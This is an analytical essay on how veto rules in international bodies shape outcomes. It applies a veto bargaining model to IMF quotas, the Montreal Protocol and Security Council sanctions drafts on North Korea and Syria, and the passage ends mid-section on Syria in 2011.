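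The same thing has happened to a quota increase that the governors approved in 2023. Both the Biden and Trump administrations asked Congress to authorise it. Lawder and Shalal report that a spending bill passed in March 2026 left the authorisation out, partly because some Republicans thought the deal would give China more influence. In May the IMF published *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). An American ambassador casts a Security Council veto in public and on the government's instructions, whereas Congress can hold up the IMF's other 190 members against the administration's wishes by leaving a clause out of a bill.

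The United States can also use its veto to keep its veto. If the IMF applied its 2010 formula again, the United States would reportedly lose about 2.5 percentage points of its vote share, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. That would leave it with roughly 14 per cent, too little for a veto. But a change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes, so it cannot happen unless the United States agrees.

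### The Montreal Protocol, where no state has a veto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which added limits on chemicals to the vague ozone convention of 1985, allows a majority to tighten those limits for everyone. The parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, Article 2 allows a two-thirds majority of those present and voting to decide "as a last resort", according to the text published by Japan's trade ministry, METI. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes a clause under which such decisions normally take effect six months after formal notification, without a new round of ratifications.

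A proposal needs more than a two-thirds majority. The original protocol also required that majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the big industrial economies. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this test with separate majorities among the developing countries and among the rest. If 140 developing and 50 industrialised countries vote, a proposal needs 127 votes in all, including at least 71 from the developing countries and 26 from the industrialised ones. Twenty-five industrialised countries could therefore block a proposal that the other 165 parties supported, but no single country could.

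The parties used this procedure in 1990 to replace the original target of halving the main chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000. At Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the phase-out date for one group, the chlorofluorocarbons, forward to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen adjustments bound every party.

Two things limit what one can conclude from this success. The parties have in practice settled their adjustments by consensus, so the majority rule has probably worked by discouraging holdouts, who know that the others could outvote them. And a majority can set the pace of cuts only for chemicals that the protocol already controls. Adding a new family of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, so each government can still decide whether to accept cuts to those chemicals.

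### Blocking a measure and escaping it

A veto prevents a measure from being adopted at all. A government without one can often still avoid a measure it dislikes by staying out, leaving, opting out or disobeying, but this does not release the other members from their obligations.

The International Whaling Commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling drew two of these responses. Norway opted out by lodging a formal objection, which the whaling convention permits, and still hunts whales as a member. Japan withdrew from the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The ban remained in place for the other members.

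The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters without the United States, which has never joined. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting, though it is an informal research note and other objections to the treaty played a part. Iran disobeyed the Security Council's 2006 demand to stop enriching uranium, but remained legally bound to stop.

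In practice, a state's refusal to join a measure may block it as surely as a veto would if the measure is pointless without that state. The British government reasoned this way about the test ban, but the clause it helped to secure went further. It turned a refusal to join into a veto over whether the treaty bound anyone, whereas otherwise the willing states would still have been bound to one another. The Montreal Protocol did nearly the opposite. It could take effect without universal membership, and it restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive.

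### Comparing the rules

The last column of the table gives the strongest measure that each rule has produced, judged by what it required and of whom.

| Organisation | Who can block alone | What they can block | Strongest measure under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Each of the five permanent members | Any non-procedural decision | Near-total trade embargo on Iraq, 1990 |
| EU foreign policy (Article 31) | Each of the 27 members | Sanctions and their renewal | Sanctions on Russia since 2022, including most oil imports |
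| EU economic measures (Article 122) | Nobody | – | Open-ended freeze of €210 billion in Russian assets |
| Conference on Disarmament | Every member | Any decision, including forwarding a treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 |
| IMF | The United States | Decisions needing 85 per cent of votes | 2010 reform of quotas and votes |
| Test ban treaty | Each of the 44 named states | Entry into force | None in force; monitoring runs provisionally |
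| Montreal Protocol | Nobody | – | Faster phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, 1992 |

Bodies whose members hold vetoes can still adopt strong measures. The embargo on Iraq passed in a body where five members had a veto, and the convention banning chemical weapons came out of one where every member did. Strong measures were also adopted under the two rules without a veto, but the voting rule does not fully explain them.

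States choose voting rules to fit the stakes. Forethought's survey draws on a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, which found that security bodies were more likely than others to require unanimity. Governments accept being outvoted when losing a vote would do them little harm. By 1992 the chemical industry had substitutes for many of the gases that the Montreal Protocol controlled, whereas a government that wants nuclear weapons sees no substitute for them. If security bodies adopt weaker measures, the cause could be the veto or the high stakes that led states to insist on it. Giving the Conference on Disarmament the Montreal Protocol's voting rule might produce stronger treaties, or it might cause the nuclear powers to leave.

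A better comparison would keep the members and the subject fixed and change only the rule. The Russian assets come close, with the same twenty-seven states and the same money before and after. The freeze became harder to end once the veto was gone. But the governments chose this measure for the new rule when twenty-five of them already supported it, so the case is little help in judging measures on which they are more evenly divided. The table also includes only measures that states adopted, and no choice of cases can fix this, because governments often do not propose measures they expect a veto holder to block.

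## How the power to block changes a text before the vote

When governments expect a veto, they often weaken their proposal until the veto holder will not block it, or they never put it to a vote. A veto that works through a threat or expectation alone is a pocket veto, and it does not appear in the voting record. A simple bargaining model helps to work out how much a drafter has to weaken a text, and when a veto should make no difference.

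### Sanctions on a scale from 0 to 10

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the model in 1978. Cameron and McCarty (2004) write in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* that such models have become an important tool for analysing institutions. Most applications involve a legislature and a president, but the model also fits a state that drafts sanctions and a permanent member that can block them.

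Suppose sanctions range from 0 (none) to 10 (the most severe), and none are in place now. The drafter wants 9 and makes a single proposal. If the veto holder blocks it, the status quo of 0 continues. Each state prefers the outcome closer to its own ideal and accepts a proposal when it is indifferent.

If a veto holder prefers a text at 2, the status quo of no sanctions is 2 points from its ideal. It accepts a text at 3, which is only 1 point away. A text at 4 is 2 points away, no worse than having no sanctions, but the veto holder blocks a text at 5, which is 3 points away. The drafter therefore proposes 4, which is less than half of what it wanted but twice what the veto holder wanted.

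In general, a veto holder whose ideal is *v* accepts a text at *x* if

*x* − *v* ≤ *v*, or *x* ≤ 2*v*.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) calls the range below 2*v*, twice the veto holder's ideal, the congruence region because both sides gain from a text there. It calls the range above 2*v* the conflict region. If the proposer's ideal is 9, a veto holder that prefers 4.5 or more accepts it, so the veto changes nothing. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) has the same threshold, with a proposer getting its ideal if the veto holder's ideal is at least half as high. A veto holder that prefers 0 accepts nothing above 0.

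When several members hold a veto, the text can be no stronger than the least willing of them will accept. If three veto holders prefer strengths of 2, 3 and 6, and each would accept up to twice its preferred strength rather than have no measure at all, the strongest text that can pass is 4. If the member that prefers 2 lost its veto, the limit would rise to 6, but removing either of the other vetoes instead would change nothing.

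Once the Council adopts a text of strength 4, that text becomes the status quo, and a veto holder that prefers 2 will block anything stronger. Under this model, the Council can tighten sanctions in steps, as it did against Iran between 2006 and 2010, only if something changes between the steps. Iran's continued refusal to suspend enrichment may have led the more reluctant members to prefer stronger sanctions than before.

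### When a coalition can act anyway

In the example so far, a veto has meant no sanctions at all. But a coalition of states may have an outside option, something it can do without the body's approval. Suppose the coalition would impose sanctions of strength 6 on its own if the Council failed to agree. It could not reach 9 alone because other countries would keep trading with the target.

A veto now leads to 6 instead of 0. For the veto holder that prefers 2, a Council text at 6 is no worse than the coalition acting at 6, so it accepts a text it would otherwise have blocked. Even a veto holder that prefers 0 would accept it. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, used a game-theoretic model to show that a superpower's ability to act outside the Council helps it reach agreements that would otherwise be vetoed, though usually not at the superpower's ideal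 point.

| Veto holder prefers | Result if a veto means no sanctions | Result if a veto means action at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |

A strong outside option helps the drafter against a veto holder that wants only weak sanctions, but it can hurt the drafter against a moderate one, as in the rows for 4 and 4.5. A veto holder that prefers 4 would accept 8 if the alternative were no sanctions, but it would rather have the coalition act at 6 than accept 8. The drafter would do better if it could promise not to act alone, but the promise would not be credible, because after a veto the drafter would prefer 6 to no sanctions.

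If the result is 6 with or without the Council, a coalition needs some other reason to seek a resolution. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that working through a neutral international organisation informs foreign leaders and publics about the coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy, which affects how much support they give. If so, the coalition has reason to make a concession in return for approval. Suppose acting alone is 1 point worse for the coalition. It will then accept any Council text from 5 upwards. The veto holder that prefers 2 will accept anything up to 6, so the two can bargain over texts between 5 and 6.

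The threat to act alone is credible only if the coalition would carry it out. In this example, acting at 6 brings the outcome 6 points closer to the coalition's ideal than doing nothing, so the cost of acting alone must be below 6 points. The veto holder may not know that cost, and Voeten found that this uncertainty can, under some conditions, lead to unilateral action that everyone would rather have avoided.

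Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied his argument to Syria. After the United States threatened air strikes over a chemical attack, Russia agreed to a plan for removing Syria's chemical weapons, and the plan was to go before the Council. The case fits the theory, but Barack Obama was struggling to win support in Congress for the strikes, and Russia may have had its own reasons for wanting the weapons gone.

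### Who holds the pen

The drafter does well in this model because it makes the only offer. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls an actor that can make such take-it-or-leave-it proposals an agenda setter. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines veto players as the individual or collective actors whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The outcomes they would all accept in place of the status quo form its "winset", and the agenda setter picks the one it likes best.

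In the first example the winset runs from 0 to 4, and the drafter picks 4. If the veto holder wrote the text instead, it would propose 2, and the state that wanted 9 would accept because 2 is better than nothing. The choice of drafter therefore changes the text by 2 points. If the veto holder prefers 4, the choice changes the text by 4 points, from 4 to 8. If the veto holder prefers 0, it makes no difference who drafts. Tsebelis also concludes that, in general, the smaller the winset, the less it matters who controls the agenda.

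The penholder, the Security Council member that leads the drafting on a subject, is usually France, the United Kingdom or the United States. But any member can submit a rival text, so the penholder's draft is rarely a final offer. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) shows that the order of voting on rival texts can matter. Suppose that texts are rated by strength, and that one permanent member wants 9 and backs a text at 3.5, while another wants 2 and backs a text at 2. Both would rather have either text than none. If the Council votes on 3.5 first, the second member can veto it, knowing that the first will then accept 2. If the Council votes on 2 first, the first member can veto it and get 3.5.

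### Side payments and deliberate ambiguity

A drafter can also offer a veto holder something unrelated to the text, such as aid or support on another issue. If the veto holder prefers 2, moving the text from 4 to 6 takes it 2 points further from the veto holder's ideal and 2 points closer to the drafter's. A deal is possible if the drafter cares more about those 2 points than the veto holder does, or if the drafter loses little by providing what it offers in return.

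Compensation can also go to the veto holder's allies. In the 1980s, European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large combustion plants under a unanimity rule, and Britain was the least ambitious member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and Britain then made concessions. It could still have blocked the measure, but isolation apparently made that less attractive.

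Deliberate ambiguity requires smaller concessions at the time. Suppose the drafter reads a phrase as requiring 7 and the veto holder reads it as requiring 1. If each expects its own reading to prevail, the drafter expects 7 instead of the 4 it could have had with clear wording, and the veto holder, which prefers 2, expects to end up only 1 point from its ideal. But if both think the two readings are equally likely to prevail, the veto holder expects to end up an average of 3 points from its ideal and would rather have no text. Ambiguity therefore helps most when each side expects its own reading to prevail. It can also help when each side mainly needs a text it can present as a success at home.

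A well-known example is Resolution 242, which the Council adopted unanimously after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The English version refers to Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "all" or "the" before "territories". This wording made agreement possible but left the extent of the withdrawal in dispute. Israel has argued that the resolution does not require it to withdraw from all the territories, while Arab governments have argued that it does and that the French version supports them.

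Ambiguity in sanctions tends to favour states that want weaker measures. Unless an outside body interprets the text, each government decides what its own exporters may sell, and a reluctant government can choose the mildest plausible reading. A veto holder can therefore accept the binding word "decides" and bargain over how precisely the measures are defined.

### Why states abstain on texts they dislike

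When a text is as strong as a permanent member will tolerate, that member can abstain rather than vote for it. Abstaining may satisfy a domestic audience, or an ally that wanted a veto. The abstaining state can also dispute the text afterwards, as the United States did over the Gaza ceasefire resolution in 2024.

Vetoing can also annoy the governments that supported the text and attract blame for whatever happens next. If this penalty is equivalent to 1 point, a veto holder that prefers 2 will accept anything up to 5 instead of 4. In general, the ceiling rises from 2*v* to 2*v* plus the penalty. With the same 1-point penalty, a veto holder that prefers 0 will tolerate a text at 1, which may help explain why very reluctant members sometimes let mild measures through.

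Game Theory 101's *Insincere Voting on the Security Council* gives another reason, which applies when a state expects an intervention whatever the Council does. A resolution helps the intervening states gather support, but it also limits what they can do. A government that opposes the intervention may therefore prefer one with Council limits to one without them. This reasoning holds only if the limits have some effect once the operation starts, and vague limits may have little.

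### The least enthusiastic party

In a 1980 book on fishing in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed a "law of the least ambitious program". According to this law, when all significant parties must agree, and they consider a measure only on its own merits, without side payments, they will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal also assumed that states act on the consequences they expect and care only about their own gains.

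Hovi and Sprinz take the law to mean that the least ambitious state's position prevails, which in the example would be 2. Underdal's word "acceptable" fits the bargaining model better, because a veto holder that prefers 2 will accept 4. The difference between the two readings depends on whether anyone can make the veto holder a final offer.

Underdal later limited his law to pivotal parties, those without which an agreement cannot work. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, took effect although the United States had rejected it. In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, Victor (2006) drew the practical lesson that climate agreements should include fewer countries, chosen for their importance. The Security Council cannot choose its permanent members this way, so France is legally pivotal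 to every sanctions resolution, even one against a country it hardly trades with.

People often confuse this theory with Tsebelis's, which is about policy stability, meaning how hard it is to change the status quo significantly. Adding veto players increases stability or leaves it unchanged, and stability tends to increase as their preferences move further apart. The theory does not predict whether the stable policy is weak or strong. Tsebelis argues that governments with several veto players keep deficits high in Italy, where high deficits are usual, and low in Switzerland, where they are not, whereas many economists blame such governments for causing deficits.

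Hovi and Sprinz give the international example of an attempt led by the United Kingdom in 1996 and 1997 to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. It failed because changing the EU treaties required unanimity, so the rule protected the more ambitious existing arrangement. Vetoes weaken new sanctions because the starting point is no sanctions, but they can also protect strong sanctions already in place.

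### How far to trust the model

Real resolutions vary on more than one dimension. Suppose a text covers both arms and oil, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The drafter wants 9 on both, while the veto holder wants 5 on arms and 0 on oil. If states judge a package by adding up its distances from their ideals, the status quo of 0 on both is 5 points away for the veto holder. It will therefore accept a package with 9 on arms and 1 on oil, which is also 5 points away (4 on arms and 1 on oil). This package averages 5, but it is severe on arms and leaves oil almost alone. So a veto may remove particular items from a text while leaving the rest as strong as the drafter wanted.

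The drafter may also not know what the veto holder will accept, a problem that *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) builds into the model. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the veto holder prefers 4 and a 40 per cent chance that it prefers 2. A text at 4 is certain to pass and leaves the drafter 5 points from its ideal. A text at 8 has a 60 per cent chance of passing, and the drafter's expected distance is

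0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2.

The gamble is better, although it fails four times in ten. With complete information, the drafter would always stop at the ceiling and no proposal would be vetoed. Actual vetoes must come from miscalculation or from something else the basic model leaves out, such as a drafter's wish to make an opponent veto a popular text in public.

In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), the proposer learns about the veto holder's preferences from each rejection and can then make another offer. A veto holder that would accept 8 as a final offer therefore has a reason to reject it when it expects the next offer to be closer to its ideal. Delay hurts both sides, but the proposer loses some of the advantage of making a final offer.

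Veto holders also have a reason to bluff. One that prefers 2 would like the drafter to think it prefers 1, because the drafter would then propose 2. A drafter who knows the truth would not believe a threat to veto anything higher, since the veto holder would accept 4. A government can make such a threat more believable by repeating it in public, where backing down would be embarrassing. Most bargaining happens in private, however, so outsiders can seldom tell a real limit from a bluff.

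These complications leave the basic effect in place but make the exact numbers unreliable. Predictions about direction are more dependable. A text should weaken as the most reluctant veto holder becomes more reluctant, and a credible outside option should make that member more willing to compromise.

### Would the text have been weak anyway?

A text may be weak because most states wanted it that way. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little. They were writing about enforcement, not vetoes, but their reasoning seriously challenges any explanation based on voting rules. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after rehearsals are cut and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras may now be playing easier music. States likewise choose which treaties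 to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect members to break.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example of two countries cutting tariffs, deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so require longer punishment to deter it. A 5 per cent cut needs two periods of punishment, while even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Two governments might therefore both want a deeper agreement but sign a shallow one because neither trusts the other to keep it. Members of a sanctions coalition have a similar problem, which abolishing the veto would not solve, because each could profit from trade that the others give up.

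Their argument also makes the Montreal Protocol weaker evidence that strong measures can be achieved without a veto. They cite research finding that the 1987 protocol largely required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. This does not show that the same was true of the later phase-outs, which went much further, but it is a reason not to credit the voting rule with all of the protocol's success.

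The evidence from international trade is mixed. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could block adoption of a panel's report. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, adopts reports automatically unless all members agree to reject them. Trade commitments deepened at about the same time, and Downs and colleagues think states would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement. Because the veto ended as part of the same change, it is unclear whether removing it led to deeper cooperation or whether governments removed it because they already wanted deeper cooperation.

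A better test is a change in the voting rule that leaves the issue and the states much the same. In the late 1980s, talks on requiring catalytic converters in European cars stalled under unanimity over how to treat small cars. According to Hovi and Sprinz, agreement on an ambitious standard became possible once the rule changed to majority voting. They acknowledge that other factors contributed, but it is hard to explain the result entirely by governments wanting a weak standard.

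Formal rules are an imperfect guide to such changes. In a database of environmental agreements cited by Hovi and Sprinz, unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of those used in practice. A body that could vote by majority may still let any member delay a decision, or the possibility of a vote may produce the consensus, as with the Montreal Protocol.

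When the veto rule stays the same, changes in preferences can help show what limits a text. If the veto is the limit, a rise in the veto holder's ideal from 2 to 3 should raise the text from 4 to 6, while a rise in the drafter's ideal from 9 to 10 should change nothing. If the veto doesn't matter, the text should follow what the other members want. If weak enforcement is the main obstacle, better monitoring or punishment should produce stronger texts even with the same veto holders and preferences.

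Successive drafts also help show a veto's effect, especially alongside records of what each government wanted. If a drafter began at 9 and removed exactly the items a veto holder objected to, it probably gave them up because of the veto, although it may have asked for more than it wanted to have something to concede. A first draft at 4 is harder to interpret, because the drafter may have wanted no more than that or may have cut the text before showing it to anyone. Internal memos could show which happened. The drafter's national sanctions could too, since a government that imposes much harsher measures on its own probably wanted more than 4.

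## What changed between draft and final text in sanctions negotiations

The Security Council repeatedly tightened sanctions on North Korea, although China and Russia could have vetoed each new round. On Syria in 2011 and 2012, and on the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, sponsors gave up most of what they first asked for, and China and Russia vetoed the texts anyway. Comparing drafts with final texts helps explain the difference by showing which clauses the sponsors removed and, sometimes, whom they were trying to satisfy.

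### North Korea: from asking for inspections to requiring them

The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. Resolution 1718 banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries, but it only called upon states to cooperate in inspecting cargo. After a second test, *Resolution 1874* (2009) gave more detail without requiring inspections. It called upon all states to inspect cargo to and from North Korea in their own territory, in line with their national laws, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it contained banned goods. This request scores 0 for obligation on the scale used earlier. The following year, the UN's panel of experts called the measures "a strong interdiction system" in a report republished by Security Council Report.

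The UN Security Council made inspections mandatory in March 2013, after North Korea's third nuclear test. In Resolution 2094, it decided that all states "shall inspect" cargo going to or from North Korea, but only if they had credible information that it contained banned goods. A government could avoid inspecting cargo by saying it had no such information. Resolution 2270 removed that condition in March 2016, after the fourth test, so states had to inspect all such cargo in their territory. *Resolution 2397* (2017) added that states "shall seize, inspect, and freeze (impound)" any ship in their ports that they had reasonable grounds to believe had broken the sanctions.

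The clause on ships at sea changed much less. Resolution 1874 called upon states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the consent of the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. A flag state that refused had to send the ship to a port for inspection. Eight years later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) repeated this almost word for word but added a penalty. If a flag state neither consented nor sent the ship to port, the Council's sanctions committee would consider listing the ship, and the flag state would then have to deregister it.

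The difference is probably due to who does the inspecting. Chinese officials inspect cargo in Chinese ports, so China could accept a binding duty there and still control how thorough the inspections were. It would not have had that control on the high seas, where the inspectors would often have been American sailors.

### Caps on coal and oil

Coal was North Korea's largest export, and nearly all of it went to China. Resolution 2270 banned the trade in 2016 but exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", leaving each buyer to judge which sales qualified. China's imports of North Korean coal rose that year. In November, Resolution 2321 replaced the exemption with an annual cap of 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million, whichever was lower. The tonnage limit was roughly a third of what China bought in 2016. In August 2017, Resolution 2371 banned all coal exports from North Korea, except Russian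 coal shipped through the port of Rajin.

North Korea imports oil, mostly from China. The Council capped these imports in September 2017 and lowered the caps in December. According to a summary in London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017), the second cap on refined products cut supplies by 89 per cent from their level that summer. The limit on crude was much looser, since it was close to the amount that outside estimates suggested China was already supplying.

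| Resolution | Inspecting cargo in a state's own territory | Coal that North Korea sells | Oil that North Korea buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874, June 2009 | Requested, on reasonable grounds | No limit | No limit |
| 2094, March 2013 | Required, given credible information | No limit | No limit |
| 2270, March 2016 | Required for all cargo | Banned, except for "livelihood purposes" | Ban on aviation fuel |
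| 2321, November 2016 | No major change | 7.5 million tonnes or $401 million a year | No major change |
| 2371, August 2017 | No major change | Banned | No major change |
| 2375, September 2017 | No major change | No major change | Refined: 2 million barrels a year. Crude: no more than each supplier sold the year before |
| 2397, December 2017 | Seizure of suspect ships in port | No major change | Refined: 500,000 barrels a year. Crude: 4 million |

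The Council adopted all seven resolutions unanimously. Each followed a nuclear test or missile launch, which fits the bargaining model's prediction that sanctions tighten in steps only when something changes between one resolution and the next. China and Russia may have come to prefer stronger sanctions as the tests continued.

China's alternative to accepting UN sanctions could also have changed. In 2017 Donald Trump was threatening North Korea with war, and the US Treasury was penalising Chinese companies that dealt with the country, so a veto might have led to something China disliked more than UN sanctions. But the duty to inspect had already become stricter in 2013 and 2016, before those threats, so they cannot explain all the changes.

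### Five days in September 2017

North Korea conducted its sixth and largest nuclear test in early September 2017. *Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017), an American text dated 6 September, includes the drafters' notes on the source of each paragraph. They marked six paragraphs "New", covering the boarding of ships, an oil embargo and a ban on textile exports. Of these new measures, only the textile ban remained almost intact in Resolution 2375, which the Council adopted on 11 September.

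| Subject | American draft, 6 September | Resolution 2375, 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Total ban | Supplies frozen at the previous year's level |
| Refined petroleum | Total ban | Capped at 2 million barrels a year from 2018 |
| Natural gas liquids and condensates | Total ban | Total ban |
| Listed ships on the high seas | Any state may use "all necessary measures" to inspect them | Inspection only with the flag state's consent |
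| Kim Jong Un, his party and government | Freeze on all their foreign assets | Left out |
| North Korean workers abroad | No new permits; expulsion of those sending money to the government | No new permits; existing contracts exempt |
| Textile exports | Banned | Banned, with 90 days to complete existing contracts |
| Russian coal through Rajin | Exemption ends | Exemption continues |
| Joint ventures | Close within 90 days | Close within 120 days; Chinese hydroelectric projects and the Rajin project exempt |

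The list of people facing a travel ban and asset freeze also shrank. The Americans had named Kim, his sister and at least three other officials. The final annex lists one person, Pak Yong Sik, a member of the ruling party's military commission.

The draft described the Council as "acting under Chapter VII", which covers both sanctions and armed force. The adopted text added "taking measures under its Article 41", the article on measures short of force, so no government could plausibly claim that the resolution authorised an attack. The final text also included several new lines about sovereignty, lower tensions and a peaceful solution, which were minor concessions for the Americans.

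Reporting from the time attributes the main cuts to the threat of a veto. American and Chinese diplomats settled the text late on the Sunday before the vote, according to the Associated Press (2017). Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, dropped the oil embargo and the forcible boarding because she faced vetoes from both China and Russia, according to *Trump Administration Pulls Back from Aggressive U.N. Resolution on North Korea*, a Foreign Policy story republished by ECFR. The resolution then passed unanimously, so the voting record does not show this pocket veto, which is the kind the model predicts.

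The cuts fit the multi-issue version of the model, in which a veto removes particular items and leaves others at nearly full strength. The text exempts Chinese power projects and a Russian railway by name, so some of the beneficiaries are obvious. But commercial interest does not explain everything, since China accepted a ban on North Korean textiles even though it was their main buyer. It seems to have objected most to measures that might bring down the government in Pyongyang or let American warships stop vessels near its coast. The law firm Steptoe's *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321 2371 2375* similarly describes the resolution as stopping short of steps likely to cause a crisis on the peninsula in the near term.

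China and Russia did not object to boarding ships as such. The year before, they had voted with the rest of the Council for Resolution 2292, which authorised inspections off Libya, and the American drafters based part of their wording on it.

The United States may have asked for more than it expected to get, and the Council's next resolution offers a partial check. After North Korea launched another long-range missile in November, the Council adopted several measures in December that it had left out in September. Resolution 2397 required states to send North Korean workers home within 24 months, which went further than the expulsion clause in the American draft. It also sanctioned the defence ministry, which the draft had targeted. The Council again left out the asset freeze on Kim, the forcible boarding of ships and the total oil embargo. The revived measures were apparently slightly more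 than China and Russia would accept in September, and the others were either far more than they would accept or bargaining chips.

### The promise in Resolution 2397 and the veto of May 2022

Resolution 2397 also contains an unusual promise in paragraph 28, where the Council decided that it "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum" if North Korea tested another nuclear weapon or intercontinental missile. Although the paragraph uses the verb "decides", it sets no amount or deadline. Any new limit would require another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

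North Korea resumed intercontinental launches in 2022, and the United States proposed a resolution that cited paragraph 28. The text, printed in the UN Security Council's *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2022), would have cut both annual oil caps by a quarter, to 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 barrels of refined products. It would also have banned tobacco exports to North Korea and frozen the assets of the Lazarus Group, a hacking unit that steals cryptocurrency. Other clauses would have relaxed existing rules, for example by letting the sanctions committee approve the UN's pandemic aid as one package instead of case by case.

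On 26 May thirteen members voted for the draft, and China and Russia vetoed it. These were the first vetoes on the subject, according to the United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2022).

The Americans first proposed halving the oil caps but later settled for a smaller cut. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) suggests that this change was not a concession to China and Russia, which opposed any new sanctions from the first round of talks on 14 April, barely engaged with the text, and skipped the last round. Other members objected to the larger cut because they feared it would hurt the population more than the weapons programme. Drafters therefore weaken texts to win votes as well as to avoid vetoes, so a weaker draft is not by itself evidence of veto pressure.

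China and Russia explained their votes after the vote, in the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022). China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that sanctions would not resolve the nuclear issue and that cutting oil during a Covid outbreak would "sever a lifeline" for the population. He blamed the United States for failing to reciprocate the steps North Korea had taken in 2018. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called new sanctions a dead end and said the 2016 and 2017 sanctions had mainly harmed ordinary people. Both ambassadors criticised American military alliances in the region.

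The humanitarian argument is serious, but it would have applied in 2017 too, when Russia and China voted for the measures Nebenzia was now criticising. Since then, talks between Trump and Kim had failed, relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the vote.

Zhang said of the promise that members should decide what action to take through consultation, without one member dictating it. China and Russia had offered to support a presidential statement, which requires consensus and imposes no sanctions. Japan's ambassador, Ishikane (2022), replied in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro* that every permanent member had agreed to the oil clause in 2017. Ishikane had the stronger argument about the type of action, because paragraph 28 specifies petroleum, which a statement cannot restrict. But Zhang was right that the amount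 was open, since even a one-barrel cut would have met the wording.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said North Korea had suspended its long-range tests for five years after the Council made the promise. The pause actually lasted a little over four years and coincided with the talks, so it is hard to say how much the clause contributed.

In the model, no version of the American text could pass. Suppose the 2017 resolutions left sanctions at 6 on the scale from 0 to 10, and China now prefers 4. China will accept anything from 2 to 6, because nothing in that range is further from 4 than the status quo is. It will veto anything above 6, whether the new draft cuts oil by 50 per cent or 5 per cent. China apparently did prefer weaker sanctions, since it and Russia had circulated a draft in October 2021 that would have eased them. The United States, which wanted stronger sanctions,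 could veto that draft. The sanctions therefore stayed at their 2017 level, which neither side preferred, although Russia later used its veto to end the panel of experts that monitored them.

The model is less useful for explaining why there was a vote, since China and Russia had been clear about their position for six weeks. Thomas-Greenfield presumably wanted them to veto in public. The General Assembly had decided a month earlier to hold a debate after every veto, which made blocking a text slightly more embarrassing, but evidently not enough to deter China and Russia.

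### Syria: concessions that did not prevent a veto

In August 2011, five months into the Syrian government's violent crackdown on protesters, the United States and the European members of the Security Council circulated a draft with an arms embargo and a freeze on the assets of President Bashar al-Assad and his associates. Russia responded with its own draft, which had no sanctions. Over the next weeks the Europeans removed the sanctions from their draft, and then the word "sanctions" itself. The version that France, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom put to the vote on 4 October condemned the repression and provided for the Council to consider its options after thirty days. These included measures under Article 41, the UN Charter's provision for sanctions, so an implicit threat of sanctions remained.

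Nine members voted for the draft, China and Russia vetoed it, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favor, so if one supporter had abstained, the draft would have failed without any veto. Other members also had doubts, so the sponsors would probably have had to soften the text even if no member had a veto.

Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, objected to the threat of sanctions in the draft resolution on Syria and complained that the text did not rule out military intervention. He also said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. In March 2011 Russia and China had abstained on Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO had then bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces until rebels overthrew him. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, said that sanctions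 or the threat of them would complicate the situation, and that the Council should respect Syria's sovereignty.

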